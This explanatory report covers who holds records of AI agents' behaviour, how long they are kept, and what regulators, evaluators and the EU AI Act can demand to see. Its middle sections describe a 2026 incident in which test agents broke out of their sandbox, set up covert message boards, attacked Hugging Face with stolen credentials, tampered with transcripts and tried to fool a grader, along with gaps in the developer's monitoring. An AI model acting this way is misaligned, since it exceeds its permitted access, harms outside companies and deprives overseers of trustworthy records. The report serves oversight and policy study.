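# Who reads detailed records of AI behaviour: regulators, research bodies and their rights of access

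## What is in a record of an AI system's behaviour, and who holds it?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude leave traces of their work on the computers that run them, including the requests people typed, the reasoning the model wrote out, the answers it gave and the files it changed. A behaviour record is any stored trace of this kind. Some behaviour records are logs, which are automatic, time-stamped lists of events such as requests, tool calls and errors. Transcripts are fuller records that hold the whole text of one run, with its inputs, outputs and actions, and sometimes the reasoning too.

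Private companies hold most of these records. The developer, which trains the model, has some, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the AI system in its own work, has others. A few are on the laptop of the person who typed the request. These records are usually the best evidence available when an AI system causes harm, or when a developer makes claims about how safely its models behave, but people outside the companies can rarely inspect them freely.

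### One task, step by step

The most detailed records come from agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software maintenance. A company's ordering service has no limit on how often a caller may use it, so one badly written program could flood it with requests. An engineer, Ada, asks a coding agent to add a limit. The fix takes three sessions and just under twenty minutes.

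The record begins with Ada's prompt. The program that runs the agent stores the prompt with a time and a session number, then sends it to the servers where the model runs, along with the files and standing instructions the model needs. So Ada has a copy, her employer can have one, and the developer receives one. If the employer rents the model through a cloud company, that company may receive the copy instead of the developer. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, Amazon processes the data rather than the model's developer.

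The next part of the record is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In the example, it is one line saying to check the guidelines and then add a "token bucket", a counter that allows each caller a set number of requests and refills over time. The developer's servers produce the full text, but the customer does not receive it. According to *Thinking*, a technical documentation page from Anthropic, which makes Claude, customers receive either an empty field or a summary written by a different model. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can send back to continue the conversation but cannot read. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also withholds the raw text from companies that build on its models. Kainan and Hershman's log format has an entry for the chain of thought, but with these models it can hold at most a summary.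 Only the developer can have a readable copy of the full reasoning, if one is kept at all.

The agent then uses its tools to read the guidelines, request a list of the service's addresses and write a new file. Each tool call leaves one entry with the instructions the agent sent and another with the result. These entries are stored on the customer's side. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that anything passing through a tool is saved in a plaintext transcript on their disk, including file contents and pasted text. The code store and any database the agent accessed keep their own server logs, which may belong to yet another company.

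An employer can also have events from Claude Code sent to its own security systems. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, these events include requests, errors, refusals and, for each tool call, whether it went ahead and whether a person or an automatic check made that decision. The traces that link a prompt to everything it set off omit the prompt's text and the tools' content unless an administrator chooses to include them. When a standing rule blocks a call, the entry does not identify the rule.

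The output lasts longest. The agent replies that it has added the limit, and the change enters the company's code history as a "commit", with an author's name and the altered lines. The commit does not show which model wrote it or what else the agent did in the process. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement that ties each commit to the sessions behind it. They acknowledge that a signature exposes later tampering but does not prove that the log was complete or true when signed, and that it cannot stop anyone from deleting the log. They present a design and report no results from its use.

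The last kind of trace comes from classifiers, programs that developers run to score traffic for signs of misuse. Developers store the scores and alerts, and Ada may never see them, though a customer does notice when the model refuses a request.

A twenty-minute task can produce a large record, and no one party holds all of it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count five layers in such a task: the person, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

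### How long the records last

A retention period is how long a company keeps a record, or must keep it, before deleting it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish retention periods for their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses their models. Anthropic's are in *API and data retention*, OpenAI's are in its guide to customer data, and Google's are in *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Data usage* covers Claude Code, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* adds a period for classifier scores. The terms below are as of December 2026.

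| Whose terms | Record | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | API prompts and outputs, most models | Not kept by default |
| Anthropic | The same, for its strongest models (Fable and Mythos) | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Sessions that its safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Classifier scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Claude Code on a personal account | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training on the data |
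| OpenAI | API monitoring logs: prompts, responses, classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Google | API prompts, context and outputs, for abuse monitoring | 55 days |

These periods suit a company looking for abuse in its current traffic but work poorly for investigators, because people often discover harm months after the event. Because the two periods for flagged chats differ, from the third year on Anthropic may still know that a classifier flagged a conversation but no longer have the conversation itself.

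Some records, many of them from agents, last much longer. Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents it hosts until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI has a similar rule for the working data of agents it hosts. Employers can audit what staff do with Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API, which provides transcripts of coding sessions on staff machines. These transcripts last six years by default. Google gives customers their own log, separate from its abuse monitoring. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this log is now on by default for new projects and lasts at most 55 days, except for any parts the customer saves. Law can lengthen all these periods, as the European Union's AI Act will for logs from AI in sensitive uses such as hiring.

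### Why there may be no record at all

One reason a record may not exist is the developer's contract with a customer. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses after it returns the answer. Companies with health or financial data want such agreements because they owe confidentiality to their own clients.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI differed on whether to offer zero retention for their strongest models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. Anthropic made 30 days' storage a condition of use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, so safety systems need past data. OpenAI accepted this premise, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software searches for patterns in content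 that stays in the customer's storage or under encryption keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share the text. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards the same arrangement. It offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for its Fable models while it introduces a scheme that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. If both schemes are widely adopted, many separate customers will hold more of the text that a few developers hold now. An authority that sends its questions to OpenAI could find that the company holds only an alert category, and would then have to work out which customer to ask.

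Claude Code deletes the transcripts on a user's own machine after 30 days by default, and the user can shorten that to one day. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer may receive no record at all. Whoever runs the model can see everything, including the raw chain of thought that paying API customers never see, and decides whether to keep a record. For this reason, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises people who run its open-weight model not to show that text to their own users. This no longer applies only to weak models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and noted that people can use them for harm without any oversight.

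Customers never see some runs, such as those in which developers test unreleased models or put agents to work on their own research. A full record of these runs may well exist, but the developer has the only copy, and the retention terms in the table do not apply because they cover customers' data. Such runs can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bengio and colleagues add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so their own staff may struggle to understand how the checking works.

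### Who might read them, and by what right

The company's own monitors, most of which are software, are the first to check the records. At Google, authorised employees may look at what the software flags. Deployers' security teams check their own logs in much the same way.

Possible readers outside the companies want different things. Regulators enforce a law and need to know whether somebody broke it. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, study and test models but generally cannot punish anyone. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or examine a developer's safety claims. An embedded evaluator does this with staff who work inside the developer and see nearly as much as an employee does. Courts and police want the records relevant to a particular case. University researchers tend to want large numbers of ordinary records rather than records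 about a particular suspect.

Regulators and research bodies depend on either compulsory or voluntary access to these records. A body can enforce compulsory access by law, through a statutory request, a subpoena or a court order. A company grants voluntary access by agreement and can withdraw it.

Compulsory access is stronger in theory, but it covers only records that still exist, and the authority has to know what to ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep data longer where the law requires it, so an order that arrives in time can stop the deletion, but one that arrives on day 31 may be too late. Voluntary access can go much deeper, because a company that wants an outside opinion can share its internal transcripts, including raw reasoning, without waiting for a court. However, the company also chooses the scope and may ask the evaluator to redact material from the report before publication.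 An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to agree.

### Four conditions

A behaviour record is useful to anyone outside the company that holds it only if four conditions all hold. As a test, suppose Ada made her fix in Claude Code, and two months later customers' addresses turn up for sale. A data protection authority suspects that the agent copied them.

1. **The record exists.** With default settings the transcript has gone from Ada's laptop. Anthropic's copy, if it ever had one, has probably gone too, unless a classifier flagged the session or the employer uses the Compliance API. The commit survives, along with any events the employer exported.
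2. **An outside body can obtain it.** The authority may have power over Ada's employer and none over a developer or cloud company in another country. A university group with the same suspicion could only ask.
3. **Someone can read it.** That takes people who can follow code and tool calls, and the means to get through the volume. Ada's three sessions would fit into an afternoon. The outside review of the July attack found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, Kainan and Hershman report, and at that size much of the reading falls to other AI systems.
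4. **Reading can lead to action.** A regulator that finds the copied addresses may be able to fine the employer or order a change. A researcher can publish. An evaluator who works under a confidentiality agreement may be able to do no more than tell the company, which then decides for itself.

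## What happened when outsiders read the records of the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of how well two of its models could break into software. OpenAI ran a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code in 41 places in the company's live systems, took working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of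 AI models attacking another company autonomously.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their raw chain of thought, and invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to read some of them. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

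### The terms

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, and the three investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood, on contract to METR. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their position was similar to that of embedded evaluators, except that they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data from OpenAI's staff, who decided what to fetch.

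The agreement covered seven questions. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing? What instructions did the agents have? What did they do, and in what order? What was their reasoning? Did they try to conceal their actions? Did they work together? And did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the outside readers to consider whether ExploitGym was partly to blame, and they found that it was. The question was reasonable, though a yes put some of the blame on a test that OpenAI didn't make. Many of the exercises are impossible to complete in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible exercise tends to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

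The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate, because these questions were outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June an agent first gained administrator rights over the internal service that agents were using to leave messages, and that 13 July was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had no mandate to check whether 26 June was the first time, and almost every transcript they read dates from 7 July or later. The window leaves out earlier messages, which agents had been leaving each other during training since May, and agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI described both in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early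 August.

METR took no payment, as is its policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

The investigators could not run the internal research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI had trained this model to be very persistent and did not intend to release it. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. So nobody from outside could test whether the model would do the same thing, or something worse, in a similar situation.

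Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, citing intellectual property, so that report only paraphrases other passages. OpenAI also cut some figures, such as the exact size of the agents' budgets, and some background on how it had trained and used the research model.

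METR partly addresses the problem of redactions by stating at the top of its report whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. The investigators wrote that, beyond the cuts mentioned in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave feedback on the drafts, and the investigators adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

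### What the later data changed

The investigators had transcripts and the messages that agents had left for one another. The message data had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The material available to them grew a great deal between visits.

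| Visit | Transcripts | Messages | Where it left the investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Unable to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | All 1.2 million entries | Clearer on the agents' reasoning, very unsure how well the agents had coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | Able to say who wrote and read which messages, and in what order |

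OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This was a sensible way to find the break-in, but it may have missed agents that helped in other ways, so it is a poor way to measure the break-in's size.

The investigators could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts by checking them against the messages. On the second visit they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the exercise with a much larger sample and concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

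On 3 August the investigators asked OpenAI for a broader set of data, but said they were happy to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, because putting the full data together would have taken substantially longer. In their second draft, on 7 August, the investigators warned that they might have missed important events. Five days later OpenAI invited them back to look at a larger set.

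This time OpenAI used a simple search, which the investigators could inspect, to find any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a particular agent. They estimate that they ended up with records of slightly over 90% of what agents did on the message board that week.

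The larger set of records changed the investigators' understanding of events as well as the totals. PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, had seemed to them to be the name of a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, which a report written on the original two-day schedule would have missed. The name usually referred to an agent that had spent days assigning work to others and that, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

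On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. A transcript is therefore good evidence of what an agent wrote but less certain evidence of what it did, unless a record that the agent could not alter agrees with it.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Those logs may be different from the transcripts it gave the investigators, or OpenAI may have had other attempts in mind. Neither document resolves the discrepancy. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts by then, but they did not see its report before publication, so they could not ask about it.

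### How far to trust the reading

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of words long, and three people could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI first had to switch off the safety filters that interfered with work on hacking material.

Wijk and colleagues report that one of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and that they did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full set but had no time to make much use of the results from three, including the search for agents evading security checks.

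The investigators were more worried that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying on purpose, but they say they are not confident that they would have caught it if one had been.

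So some of the findings deserve more trust than others. A plain text search can establish roughly how many agents used the message board, but the findings about what the agents were trying to do, and how honest they were about it, depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

OpenAI mostly treats the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours the agents had a general way to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they looked for a way to fool it. Hiding the answers better would do much to prevent a repeat if the agents had only wanted to steal them, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and want to hide their cheating.

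The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched for any that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

### What OpenAI's own monitoring missed

According to OpenAI's report, its staff had noticed early signs of this. Around 26 May an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that some agents had reached the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents had turned an internal software library into a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

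On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the library offline, and the next day responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it down, rebuilt it and closed the security holes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time.

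Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. After Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its clean-up.

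This was largely a failure to act. OpenAI had the records, and by 27 June someone had read enough of them to describe the message board. But OpenAI was also not reading the most revealing part, the chains of thought. It already had software to monitor them, but used it mainly on its staff's coding agents and paid less attention to research work such as training and tests.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It wants alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the work unless they can establish within half an hour that the alert is a false alarm. It is also building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once, and drawing up rules on who makes that decision. It cut back the research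 systems' internet access, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

The rule about pausing is probably the most important of these changes, because on 27 June the alarm worked but the test continued. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But it is easier to design an alarm for an attack you have already studied, and the agreement gave the investigators no mandate to test the claim.

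### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it accepted OpenAI's terms, METR had published its view of what such an investigation should involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to track every incident in which an agent clearly acts against the intentions of its developers or users. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review a deep investigation of the worst incidents. METR had documented 44 incidents of this kind in a May report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

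METR thinks a full investigation should first establish what happened: which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then look for the cause and determine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months and accepts that a narrower first inquiry can get basic facts to the public sooner.

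| What METR thinks a full investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
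| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases the model had earned a reward for it. This may be the most important claim in either report, since it suggests that OpenAI had been unintentionally teaching the model to behave this way. No outsider has checked the claim, and readers can't judge it from samples because OpenAI's report has "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", as the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains.

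### Should METR have accepted these terms?

Some readers thought the terms were far too restrictive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter there welcomed the access but called the team "way too small" and the scope much too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and the authors depend on OpenAI's goodwill for their next invitation. This commenter wanted the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted legislation if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

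The complaint about dates is the strongest of these. Platformer pointed out that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The investigators' scope did not include what the agents did with that access, and OpenAI has written little about it. OpenAI says it treats this incident separately because it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. That is a reasonable way to define the attack, but anyone who wants to know whether a developer can lose control of its own computers would look first at that week, and no independent investigator has reported on it.

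Wijk and colleagues give several reasons for working within the limits. They think it is very valuable to bring outsiders in early, while the company is still working out what happened, and waiting for complete data would have delayed the report. They also did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" of this risk and that it affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

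OpenAI could have published only its own report, but it let outside investigators in. After they started work on site, it tripled their time and gave them more than four times as many transcripts as they had at the end of the first visit. The resulting report also discloses that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts held less than a third of the relevant activity, and that agents had tampered with some of the records.

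The footnote is still uncomfortable to read in an independent report. Readers can see where the authors mark a cut, but they can't tell whether the authors softened a sentence because they wanted companies to keep inviting people like them. The report is measured throughout, but Cotra, writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence the same week, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

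On 10 August Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI asking for the logs, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August and pointed him to its conference talk, its blog post and the METR and Redwood report. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was "not public release". He still wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the data they took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. He asked for full answers by 15 September. A single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline.

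## What can European authorities demand to see?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can fine an AI company that refuses to answer its questions, whereas Casar had no way to make OpenAI hand over its logs. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to companies selling AI in the EU, wherever they are based.

The Act has separate rules for two kinds of AI. High-risk AI systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and the Commission supervises them through its AI Office in Brussels. Of the two sets of rules, only the high-risk rules require logs, and they mostly don't apply yet. The rules for general-purpose models already apply.

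### High-risk systems: logs, but not before December 2027

European law uses the word "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market. The provider and the deployer each have duties.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
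| 21 | The provider gives an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 73 | The provider reports a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it |
| 74 | The provider opens its documentation, and the data it used to train and test the system, to the authorities |
| 78 | Authorities protect trade secrets and other confidential material they obtain |

Article 12 leaves the content of a log fairly open. The log must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working, but it need not contain the full text of inputs and outputs, or a chain of thought. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face-recognition cameras. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

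Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants and runs it on its own computers. A rejected applicant complains, and the authority asks the vendor for the logs. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, the vendor must give access only to logs under its control, and here the employer has them. The authority can still ask the employer. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online copy, applies the EU's general law on product inspections to AI and covers deployers, such as this employer. That law lets inspectors demand data. But if the complaint arrives more than six months after the log was made, the employer may lawfully have deleted it.

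An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient.

Article 73 helps preserve evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

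Most of these rules do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the main high-risk requirements. The law firm WSGR gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety rules. The duties to log, to keep logs and to show them to authorities now start on those dates. The rules on incident reports and access to documents are in a different chapter, but they also concern high-risk systems, so authorities can do little with them until the postponed requirements apply.

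These rules would not have helped with Ada's coding agent even in 2028, because maintaining a shop's ordering service is not a listed use. The transcript on her laptop could still disappear after 30 days.

### General-purpose models: the power to insist

Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission could use a developer's most advanced model only if the developer agreed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at the time that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

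The simplest of these powers is the request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the provider complies. A transcript could count as additional information. But the request has to state its purpose, so the Commission would need to connect the transcript to one of the provider's duties and could not ask simply to browse the provider's records.

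If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause, such as helping with biological weapons or escaping human control. *Article 92* of the Act allows access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing.

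The European Commission set out the details of this access in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it, and anything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

This is much more than OpenAI gave METR and Redwood. However, the regulation is about access to a model, and its list does not mention records of what the model did. Officials could argue that an employee's level of access includes the transcripts an employee can search, but a request under Article 91 looks like the safer way to get them.

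Neither article requires developers to create or keep transcripts. The six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so whether an official can get last spring's transcripts depends largely on how long the developer chose to keep them.

It is also unclear whether officials can make staff answer questions. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviews, but Fortune reported in July that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' employees during investigations. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) also lists questioning staff among the Commission's powers.

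Under Article 93, the Commission can act on what it learns by requiring a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict or recall a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the provider must appear to have broken the Act.

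### The fine for refusing

Under *Article 101* of the Act, a provider that fails to comply with an information request, or withholds access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure may come from Article 99, which uses it for companies that give misleading information to national authorities.

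Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company could not treat that as a routine cost of keeping its records private.

In practice, a company that doesn't answer the Commission's first request may not be fined. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission responds to silence by issuing a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't distinguish between a first and a second request, but Article 91 requires a request to warn of fines only for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which fits Euractiv's account. A company may therefore risk a fine sooner for sending a false answer than for sending none.

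### What companies have to report unprompted

Because a regulator can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The report should describe the chain of events and, when the company has worked out the cause, the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them.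 Signatories keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years.

Under the Code, signatories also send the AI Office some transcripts before releasing one of their most advanced models. These are part of a report on the model's risks, which includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples can be full agent runs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is very few, given that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but random sampling prevents the company from choosing which ones to send.

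An incident in 2026 showed how these reporting duties can fail. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

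The Code's deadlines depend on harm or a breach, and none of them clearly applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm. But agents setting up their own message channel was also an early sign of the Hugging Face attack, and regulators would presumably want to know about such behaviour before anything is stolen. OpenAI has said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events.

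The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. Anyone can use a separate tool to complain about a provider whose AI systems the AI Office supervises, and companies that build on someone else's model have their own channel. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of the three for obtaining transcripts, because an employee can tell officials which records exist and what to ask for.

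### Would the Act reach the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. The high-risk rules don't apply, because a hacking test is not one of the listed uses. The only remaining option is Article 91, and lawyers disagree on whether it applies.

Two provisions limit the Commission's access to information about models that are not yet on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Articles 91 to 93 cover only providers of general-purpose AI models, so the Commission cannot use them to request information about a model outside that definition.

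Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, similarly concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

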